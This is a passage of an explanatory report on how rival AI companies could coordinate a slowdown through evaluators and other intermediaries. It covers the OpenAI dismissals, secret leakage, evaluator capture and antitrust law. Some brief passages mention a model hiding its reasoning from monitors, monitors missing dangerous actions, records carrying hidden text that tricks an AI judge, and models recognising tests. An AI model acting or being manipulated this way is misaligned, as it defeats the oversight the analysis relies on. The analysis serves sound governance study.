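- Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced.

It would be hard to write one agreement that meets Moore's condition and addresses Drago's warning. The signatories agreed that the option to slow down should exist, but they did not agree on who should control it or when to use it.

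John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, gave the best reason for signing anyway. He thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, meaning that everybody knows this and knows that the others know it too. This matters a lot in an assurance game, because a company that would wait if its rivals did needs to know that they would do the same. Schulman has a wide view of the industry, having co-founded OpenAI and worked at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines.

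Most people gave up little by signing a statement, and their signatures committed no company to anything. Zhao signed in July, and in September his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected to a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI came closer to its staff's position. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's response that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

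### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni were unusually well placed to connect the companies. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Before joining OpenAI, they started a position paper with researchers from across the industry. It argued for preserving people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Wang coined the term "pacing" at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers' letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

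On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says the three published their letter on 8 October and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a significant breach of trust. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no more specific reason.

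The researchers said they had worked within OpenAI's norms at the time, and denied being the source of a press leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

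Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI objected to, who received it or which rule sharing it broke. The three employees may not have done the same thing, since Korbak described contact with METR and Balesni described work with other companies. Both sides could also be partly right. Korbak could have been assigned to talk to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI's rules forbade sharing. OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more strictly than usual because these employees had become inconvenient, but no public evidence establishes its motive.

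OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it evidently had no objection to METR itself. That is consistent with OpenAI's own account, but also with OpenAI wanting closer control over what evaluators hear.

### Answering to two sides

An engineer may know that her company's monitoring system missed several dangerous actions by an unreleased model. If an evaluator inside the company asks her whether the system works well, a full answer would reveal what the model can do, which her contract requires her to keep confidential. A vague answer would let the evaluator publish a false reassurance that rivals might rely on. She may also own shares in her employer and hope to work for the evaluator one day.

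Von Hippel thought an engineer's interests and her employer's could coincide. She builds a good reputation by helping engineers at other companies while guarding vital secrets, because nobody wants to hire a person with "a penchant for betrayal". But this fails when the vital secret is itself a safety problem, because refusing to discuss it protects her reputation with employers but keeps the evaluator from learning about the problem.

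After the October dismissals, a cautious engineer will probably say less. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that if normal conduct can suddenly lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An evaluator who hears less will catch fewer broken promises, so her reports will reassure a rival less. A clear rule, even a strict one, would probably do less damage than an unclear one, because staff would know what they could discuss.

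### Protections and their gaps

Whistleblower law protects some people who report danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to punish staff who work on critical safety risks if those staff report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. The staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. A federal law also lets anyone give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

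Neither law's list of recipients includes METR, Apollo or a friend at a rival company. SB 53 doesn't protect ordinary technical help, such as explaining how to fix a monitor. A company that breaks a private promise to delay a release may not have broken any law. Because SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, one of them could give its staff more protection by writing such a promise into its framework.

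In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with their own boards, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

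The evaluators' agreements now provide a channel to such organisations, but it is not anonymous and exists mainly to control what evaluators publish. Apollo's agreement limits what it may publish from conversations with OpenAI's employees, but that does not by itself protect the employee who talked. According to Mowshowitz, some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November agreements unacceptable.

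Getting written permission to share a document is safer for an individual than removing the sensitive parts oneself, as Balesni did. If a manager approves a particular document for a particular evaluator, the company will find it hard to call sending it a breach of trust. Without that approval, the company may later disagree about what was sensitive. But permission rarely covers follow-up questions, from which evaluators often learn the most. A manager can also refuse permission, and has the most reason to when the document is embarrassing. For someone who has changed jobs, the new employer's permission isn't enough, because it can't release her from the promises she made to the old one.

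## When does an intermediary leak one rival's secrets to another?

An evaluator or a cloud supplier can hold several rival AI developers' secrets at once, and each developer may fear that its own will leak. The best evidence on whether this fear is justified comes from other industries, where researchers have studied start-ups that share an investor and large companies that avoid sharing a bank or an auditor.

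### Start-ups with the same investor

*Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues, 2015) covers all 147 American start-ups founded from 1986 to 2007 that made devices for minimally invasive surgery (surgery through small cuts) and had raised money from venture capital funds. These funds buy stakes in young companies, advise them closely and often sit on their boards. Of the 751 funds involved, 133 had backed competing companies. For each year, the researchers counted how many rivals shared an investor with a start-up and how many of the start-up's devices US regulators approved.

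One study estimated that sharing an investor with one rival, rather than none, reduced a start-up's approvals in a year by about 30%. The loss fell on start-ups that mattered less to the investor. It was an estimated 55% when the investor had funded the rival more often, and there was no loss when it had funded the start-up more often. Start-ups also did much worse when the shared investor was closer to their rival than when it was closer to them.

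The researchers' evidence of leaks is indirect. People in the industry told them that investors passed on product designs and lessons from dealing with regulators. Patent citations are another clue. Rivals cited each other's patents about four times as often after they came to share an investor, while citations between companies that didn't compete rose just under threefold. But even without a leak, a weak start-up might both lose its investor's interest and release fewer products. Pahnke and colleagues therefore compared start-ups before and after they came to share an investor with a rival, alongside similar start-ups that didn't. The result was in the same direction but only marginally significant, so the 30% is a rough figure.

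They had expected investors with good reputations to leak less. But sharing a fund whose reputation was rated 75 out of 100 was associated with a loss of almost 80%, compared with 35% for a fund rated 25. They suggest that a well-regarded fund that backs competitors may help each of them less. If so, the extra loss doesn't come from leaks, but the finding still doesn't support the hope that an intermediary's good reputation will protect its clients.

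Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger, in *How Do Social Defenses Work?*, point out that young technology firms badly need their partners' resources and have ideas those partners could take. AI companies are in the same position with cloud suppliers, because they need computing power to train models. A supplier may also favour one company over its rivals. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, has invested in it and competes with it. An evaluator such as METR, which takes no payment from the companies, has less reason to favour one of them, and a company can refuse it access.

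### Companies that won't share a bank or an auditor

Large companies have more choice of intermediary, and they often use it to avoid the risk of leaks. *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2008) examined 12,016 sales of shares and bonds by large American companies from 1975 to 2003. The investment bank that manages a sale learns a lot about the seller's plans, and few banks worked for two of the biggest companies in the same industry.

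Bank mergers provided a test, because they could leave a company sharing a bank with a rival through no choice of its own. In 18 cases, a company's bank merged with the bank of one of the three largest companies in its industry. In 17 of them, the company used a different bank for its next sale of shares. By comparison, 63% switched after mergers that did not involve a large rival's bank, and about 50% switched when there had been no merger.

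Regulated companies that didn't compete with each other seemed not to mind sharing a bank, but their attitude changed after deregulation. This suggests that these companies weren't simply worried that a shared bank would be too busy for them. After deregulation, working for one of an industry's top three companies cut a bank's chance of managing a competitor's share sale by about a third, though this test used only 126 share sales. Across all industries, a company selling shares was about 55% less likely to choose a bank that still worked for a major rival than one that had recently stopped. In the published version of the paper, Asker and Ljungqvist (2010) added that the wish to avoid shared banks had a substantial effect on how much companies invested.

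Aobdia (2015) found a similar reluctance to share auditors, who check companies' accounts and see much of their confidential information. Zhao (2021), in *The Impact of Trade Secrets Law on Auditor Sharing Among Peer Companies*, describes the three kinds of event Aobdia used: mergers of big audit firms, tariff cuts that increased competition, and a 1994 change in Texas that made it easier for staff to join a rival. After large tariff cuts, the chance that two rivals shared an auditor fell by about 2 percentage points, against an average of 19%. In Texas it rose by about 1 point, against an average of 22%, probably because departing staff could now take secrets to rivals anyway.

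Companies also have a reason to share an auditor with rivals, since an auditor who knows an industry may do better work. Zhao cites a 2020 study by Bills and colleagues, who found that companies with similar products were more likely to share an auditor, though less so where leaks would be harmful. Zhao used 226,600 observations of company pairs from 2000 to 2017 to study what happened when state courts let employers stop staff from joining rivals. On average, companies shared audit offices as much as before, but those with trade secrets became less likely to.

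AI companies have many trade secrets and few evaluators to choose from. If each company insisted on an evaluator that no rival used, its secrets would be safer, but nobody could tell one company whether another was keeping a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given METR access, and have protected their secrets by limiting what it can see or publish. The evidence on banks and auditors suggests that they will keep doing so. That evidence shows that companies fear leaks, but it doesn't show that leaks are common.

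### How a secret gets out without anyone telling it

The simplest leak is deliberate, as when an investor tells its favourite start-up what a rival is building. Contracts and lawsuits offer some protection against this, because someone is to blame and there is often a record.

An intermediary can also use what she knows without meaning to. Suppose an evaluator learns at Anthropic that a promising training method wasted six months of work. OpenAI's engineers then tell her they plan to try it. She doesn't mention Anthropic's experience, but she asks an unusually sharp question, perhaps without realising why, and they drop the idea.

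Auditors seem to influence their clients in a similar way. According to *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, companies with the same auditor made more similar decisions about investment, research and advertising. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, and companies that had shared it grew less alike. In *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?*, Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026) found that companies using the same local audit office cited each other's patents 6.6% more. For pairs that came to share an office because of Andersen's collapse, the increase was 6.0%. Patents are public, so Tian and colleagues think auditors were helping clients notice useful inventions, not passing on secrets.

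This kind of influence would be hard to ban, because clients hire an auditor partly for her experience. AI companies should even welcome some of it, since an evaluator who has found a flaw in one company's monitoring ought to look for the same flaw at the next.

Rivals can also infer a secret from an intermediary's behaviour. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic's newest model has learned to hide its reasoning from monitors. Suppose also that an evaluator would ask OpenAI about the problem 90% of the time if she had seen it at Anthropic, and 10% if she hadn't. If she asks, OpenAI should raise its estimate to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%. If she put the same list of questions to every company, OpenAI would learn nothing from being asked. A cloud supplier can reveal as much by telling a customer that it has no large block of chips free until March,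 since only a few other customers could have booked one.

### What an average gives away

Evaluators could publish only combined figures, but a company can sometimes use these to work out a rival's figure. Suppose two companies each monitor some share of their AI agents' actions, and an evaluator publishes only the average, 70%. Company A knows its own figure is 90%, so it can calculate that company B's is 2 × 70 − 90 = 50%. B can work out A's figure in the same way.

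If company C joins with a figure of 70%, the average is still 70%. A now learns only that B's and C's figures add up to 3 × 70 − 90 = 120, so they might be 50 and 70, or 60 each. In general, each company learns the total of the others' figures. But if A and C share their figures with each other, they can work out B's.

Extreme averages also reveal individual figures. If the average for three companies is 98% and A's own figure is 94%, the other two figures add up to 200%, so both companies must monitor everything. Changes in membership are worse, because even outsiders can do the subtraction. If a fourth company joins and the average falls from 70% to 65% while the other three figures stay the same, the newcomer's figure is 4 × 65 − 3 × 70 = 50%.

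An evaluator might therefore publish an average only if a minimum number of companies, say five, contribute. The evaluator would still have to withhold figures when membership changed, and could not stop companies from sharing their figures with each other. ASIAS, which pools data from 46 airlines, can easily meet a minimum of five. If only six frontier AI companies took part and two dropped out, the evaluator could not publish an average.

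### Separate teams, waiting periods and short answers

An evaluation group can send different people to each company and forbid them to discuss their work. Kang, Lennox and Pandey, in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, found that rivals worried about leaks avoided sharing an audit partner (the senior accountant in charge of an audit) but not an audit office. Clients apparently think separate people are enough protection. They may be too trusting, because the extra patent citations that Tian and colleagues found were concentrated among clients of the same office. Separate teams also can't compare two companies, so somebody above them has to see both sets of results, and in a small organisation that person probably talks to both teams every day.

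A cooling-off period stops an evaluator from going straight from one company to its rival. Fresh knowledge of a competitor does seem valuable. Kleppe (2020), in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance*, found significant gains at companies that hired an auditor a competitor had just dismissed. In some of Asker and Ljungqvist's estimates, companies were more than twice as likely to choose a bank that had recently lost a major rival as a client, though they may also have valued its general industry experience. AI moves so fast that much of an evaluator's knowledge might be stale within a few months. But a cooling-off period doesn't help when one organisation works at both companies at once, as it must to check a mutual promise.

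An intermediary that reports only yes or no gives away much less, if the companies choose the question well. A report that Anthropic kept its promise of a 14-day wait also reveals that it has a new model. If OpenAI asks instead whether Anthropic has broken the promise this quarter, the answer is "no" both when Anthropic waited and when it trained nothing.

Repeated questions can also leak secrets. A rival that can ask whether a model's test score is above any number it chooses can find a whole-number score between 1 and 100 in seven questions, because each answer halves the range and 2⁷ is 128. The companies should therefore agree on the questions and dates in advance, and the evaluator must keep to the dates. If she reports "no breach" every month and then misses one, the rival will have reason to suspect a breach. Even then, the rival has to trust her judgment, because a yes or no comes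 without evidence.

### Calculating without showing the figures

Companies can also use secure computation, a set of methods that let them calculate a joint result without showing anyone their data. Andrew Yao, one of the scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, posed a version of the problem in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth.

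To calculate an average, each company can split its figure into random pieces that add up to it, keep one piece and give one to each of the other companies. The table uses the three companies from the earlier example.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Secret figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | 30 | 85 | −25 | 90 |
| **Company B** | 10 | −40 | 80 | 50 |
| **Company C** | 95 | 20 | −45 | 70 |
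| **Total announced** | 135 | 65 | 10 | 210 |

Each company adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that total. The three totals add up to 210, so the average is 70%, and no company has seen another's figure. Real systems choose the pieces so that a single piece is guaranteed to reveal nothing.

Secure computation protects companies from a careless or dishonest evaluator, but A can still subtract its own figure from the total to learn the others' combined figure. The calculation also can't detect a lie. If B monitors 50% of its agents' actions and enters 90%, the others will get a false average, so somebody still has to inspect B's records. Harder questions, such as whether those records show a model deceiving its monitors, need judgment as well as arithmetic. Secure computation is also far slower than ordinary computing. Companies should be careful about calculating who is ahead,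 because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing that can make a race more dangerous.

### An AI that can release only one answer

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes using trusted AI intermediaries to monitor agreements. These systems would examine highly sensitive information but be unable to disclose it to the other side. An AI system could read far more records than a human evaluator, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards.

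Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI want to check that both are keeping a promise to wait 14 days. They could put an AI model on a sealed computer and give it both companies' records. Ordinary software would limit the model's output to "yes", "no" or "can't tell" for each company, so even a model that tried to leak secrets could send out nothing else. The operators would then wipe the machine. A rival could not hire the model or draw secrets out of it in conversation, as it might with a human intermediary.

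Both companies could trust this arrangement only if several things were true:

- They can confirm that the computer is running the software they agreed on, and that nobody, including its owner, can copy what it reads.
- The model has no hidden loyalty. Some of the strongest models come from the companies under inspection, and OpenAI would have reason to distrust Claude as a judge of Anthropic's records. Even with a model from somebody else, both would need to know that nobody had tampered with its training.
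- The records are genuine and complete. A sealed model can't visit a data centre that a company has left out of its files, so people would still have to check.
- Neither company can hide text in its records that tricks the model into giving the answer it wants.
- The model judges as well in a real dispute as it did in testing. This is hard to establish, because AI models can often recognise tests.

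Forethought concedes that neither the security needed for high-stakes negotiation nor a fully neutral AI judge is possible today. It also notes that a company will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, however good the system is, and warns that AI companies could use confidential tools to collude against everybody else. A machine that erases everything would leave investigators with nothing to examine. Keeping a locked copy for a court would solve that problem, but the copy could be stolen.

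Forethought therefore suggests starting with lower-stakes decisions. The 14-day wait might suit an early trial because the model would mostly compare dates, and a human evaluator with access to both sets of records could check its answers.

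## When does an intermediary serve one party, its funders or itself?

An intermediary is captured when it serves one party, its funders or itself instead of its assigned purpose. The people who check AI companies' promises need salaries, office space and future work, and whoever provides these can influence them. An evaluator who keeps every secret is still useless if she avoids questions that would annoy the company.

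### Why brokers rarely stay in the middle

Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom argued in *Stabilizing brokerage* (2011) that brokerage is fragile. Each side has to trust someone who also deals with the other. The broker may profit from keeping them apart, like Simmel's *tertius gaudens*, and the parties may drop the broker once they can deal directly. The paper identified three arrangements that can stabilize the relationship, each with a drawback.

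One way to keep a broker neutral is to isolate her from both sides. Some medieval Italian cities that hired a judge from elsewhere also forbade him to dine with the citizens. This approach compromises neutrality least, but an isolated broker hears little and has no friends to defend her. For example, an evaluator who never has lunch with a company's engineers may not hear that a monitor failed last week.

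Another approach is to tie the broker to one side, as an estate agent works for the seller. The broker is no longer neutral, but buyers can allow for that because they know whom she serves. The arrangement becomes dangerous when people mistake a tied broker for a neutral one.

The third is to make brokerage a salaried job within an organisation, with rules. Golub and colleagues thought this might be the most stable arrangement, though it needs the most support from other institutions. The broker is then only as neutral as the organisation. An INPO inspector has little reason to favour one utility over another, but all the utilities fund INPO, so its neutrality between the industry and the public is less certain.

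An embedded evaluator has a separate employer but works in the AI company's offices, on its laptops. Her loyalties may depend on who pays her, who can end her placement, and where she hopes to work next.

### When polluters choose their auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution.

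Some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper testing at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. This happened under seemingly strict rules. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

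Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system, chosen at random, and changed four things for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
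2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

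The engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, but the engineers found 59% over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors reported too few very clean plants as well as too few dirty ones, which suggests that many were making up plausible figures.

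Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, these figures also show how often a pass was correct. Under the old system, about 56% of readings were within the limit but auditors passed about 85%, so about 66% of passes were correct (0.557/0.845). Under the new system, about 62% were within the limit and auditors passed 67%, so about 92% of passes were correct.

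The reforms changed how audit firms reported, rather than just attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest plants had reduced their emissions the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the plants.

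Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked her readings, and an auditor who relied on plants to hire her would still gain from a reputation for leniency. The reforms didn't end false reporting, and they might work differently in another industry. But the experiment shows that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on how she gets her work.

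### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Investors used to pay, but they could share ratings with each other for free.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest payment biases credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans repackaged as bonds. The team that monitored the bonds afterwards judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between the two teams'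 assessments predicted later downgrades.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat, because nobody assigned the agencies at random. But there is no obvious reason why honest differences of opinion would grow with the amount of business at stake.

Reform has been hard. In 2010 US senators proposed that a public board assign agencies to rate certain new bonds, but Congress settled for a study of the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Issuers like to choose their raters, and the investors who would benefit from better ratings are too scattered to organise.

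### The money behind AI's intermediaries

The table shows where some intermediaries between AI companies get their money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Accenture deal, and the figures for Transluce come from its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. METR's statement about payment appears in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and Gyges traced METR's grant.

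| Intermediary | Money and resources | Possible source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six member companies | All six would dislike a finding that embarrassed the industry |
| METR | Grants, and free AI use from Anthropic | $10 million came through a programme whose funder has backers invested in Anthropic |
| Transluce | In 2025, 32% of revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as donations | It is assessing OpenAI |
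| Accenture | Anthropic pays directly for the evaluation work | It has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

The Accenture deal is closest to the old system in Gujarat, since Anthropic chose the evaluator and pays it. When it announced the deal, Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither existed yet. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

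On the same day, 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company it evaluates. Accenture seems to fail this condition because it is a very large customer.

Accenture earns around $70 billion a year, so it can afford to lose Anthropic's fees, but the people running Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations, may depend on Anthropic more than the wider company does. At Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's false accounts, the Houston partners had much more to lose from losing Enron than the firm did. Andersen earned only $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its revenue, and could have done without it.

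Transluce's donations came from individuals, who attached no conditions, and it refuses money that would give a funder control over its findings. But it received five times as much from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's. If that makes it favor Anthropic, OpenAI would have less reason to believe its reassurances about Anthropic, as in Kydd's model of trust. It could also be biased against Anthropic, since Anthropic employees who donate to an AI watchdog may be the ones who most want oversight of their employer.

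METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens are also worth money, but METR mostly used Anthropic's tokens to analyse data, so they look more like a research expense than a reward. Gyges also traces the $10 million grant through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that nobody can prove the charity meant the money for METR.

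*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) raises concerns about a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies had the same links to their inspectors, and applies METR's own policy test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would. This is a problem even if no donor ever influenced a finding, because an evaluator's report can persuade a rival to wait only if the rival believes the evaluator.

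The Frontier Model Forum already has pooled funding, which gives it less reason to favour one member over another. But its members run it, whereas the plants in Gujarat didn't control the fund that paid their auditors.

### Jobs, shares and invitations

An evaluator can disclose a grant more easily than a hope of being hired by the developer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff, with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there.

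Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The evaluators' standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether staff on an evaluation simultaneously work for the company or a direct competitor, and METR could truthfully answer no. The public knows about the talks only because METR disclosed them, which counts in its favour, but the standard's checklist has no question that would have revealed them. The checklist also doesn't cover recent jobs, while the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

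Evaluators could agree not to discuss jobs with a company while assessing it or for a year afterwards. A ban on hiring a company's former employees as evaluators would be a worse idea, because they may know where to look. For example, a METR researcher who had worked at OpenAI contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. In many cases, it would be enough to disclose the past employment and not let former employees judge their own past work.

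Share ownership is simpler to deal with. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce owns no shares in AI developers, and it removes people from an evaluation if they or their spouses have a significant financial interest in the developer.

Goodfire is a harder case. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and it now works inside OpenAI. It isn't known whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz says Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Turning down that much is good evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But its owners now know what OpenAI might pay, and a very critical report could deter a future buyer.

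Companies can also influence evaluators by deciding whether to invite them back. This is hard to regulate because an evaluator may soften a report to keep her access without ever receiving a threat or offer she could disclose. The signatories of the September letter wanted protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Such funding would keep an evaluator employed, but only a law or a binding contract could protect her access to the company.

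Apollo Research bases many of its principles on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. It also warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. In that case, the company has no need to capture its evaluators because it can safely ignore them.

### Two accusations of regulatory capture

Critics also accuse Anthropic of trying to capture the government. In August 2026 David Sacks repeated his claim that Amodei uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open models (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences, and it is notorious for its queues. Sacks thinks an AI regulator would similarly leave models waiting for approval while China's developers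 carried on.

Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, but wants more government involvement. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but criticizes him for trusting the industry to regulate itself and for proposing that the law require tests Anthropic already does. He expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen unless they have the legal power that bank supervisors have.

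In August, Amodei replied to his critics that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models.

These exemptions are a good answer to Sacks's claim about start-ups. They are less help to a company about to cross the threshold, and they don't address the advantage Anthropic would get from a joint slowdown, which could preserve its lead. Sacks, a technology investor, has interests of his own. Kahn points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite plenty of regulation. The comparison is limited, because very few companies could afford to train a frontier model even without rules.

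Amodei wrote a month before Karpf, so his reply doesn't cover who would enforce the rules. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic gives Karpf some support. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. Such a bill is more plausible from a company that wanted to choose its own rules than from one that only wanted to burden its rivals with rules.

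### How to spot a captured evaluator

An evaluator may agree with a company because the company has captured it or because the company is right. One favourable report isn't enough to tell which, but a series of reports might be.

In Gujarat, the clue was how many readings fell just below the legal limit. An AI evaluator whose findings always fell just short of a company's own danger threshold would deserve the same suspicion. METR has done the opposite at Anthropic. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of Anthropic's report was less certain. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A captured evaluator could easily have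 accepted the public wording, which was true.

Public criticism can also be for show, since a company might tolerate complaints about its wording as long as nobody delays a product. It therefore matters how the company treats evaluators after they criticise it. METR criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in October. That is encouraging, but a harder test will come when an evaluator's finding would delay a release worth billions of dollars.

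Readers could also look for the pattern Strobl and Xia found in credit ratings by checking whether an evaluator is more lenient with companies that pay it, host it or hire its staff. METR could provide this evidence by asking Anthropic and OpenAI the same questions. A second group could then repeat a random sample of METR's checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Repeating the checks would also catch evaluators who serve themselves. An organisation that raises money by warning about AI may gain from alarming findings, and one that fears for its reputation may prefer to warn when it is unsure. Their mistakes would mostly overstate the danger, while a captured evaluator's would mostly favour the company. An honest evaluator should err in both directions.

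## When does coordination through a third party break competition law?

An evaluator who tells OpenAI that Anthropic is keeping a promise to delay a model helps two competitors keep products off the market. Even if she is honest, independent and right about the danger, a court would still ask whether the companies had agreed to delay their models. Never having spoken to each other would not help them much.

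### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, dates from 1890 and forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the companies can't defend it by showing that the price was fair or their motive was good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Two AI companies that agreed to charge at least $30 a month would almost certainly lose under the per se rule. If they wrote a shared test for whether a model can help make biological weapons, a court would use the rule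 of reason, and they would probably win.

A plaintiff suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act has to prove an agreement. A company that delays a model on its own doesn't break Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case that rested on little more than competitors behaving alike.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law. States and private plaintiffs can sue too, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

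### Why a go-between is no defence

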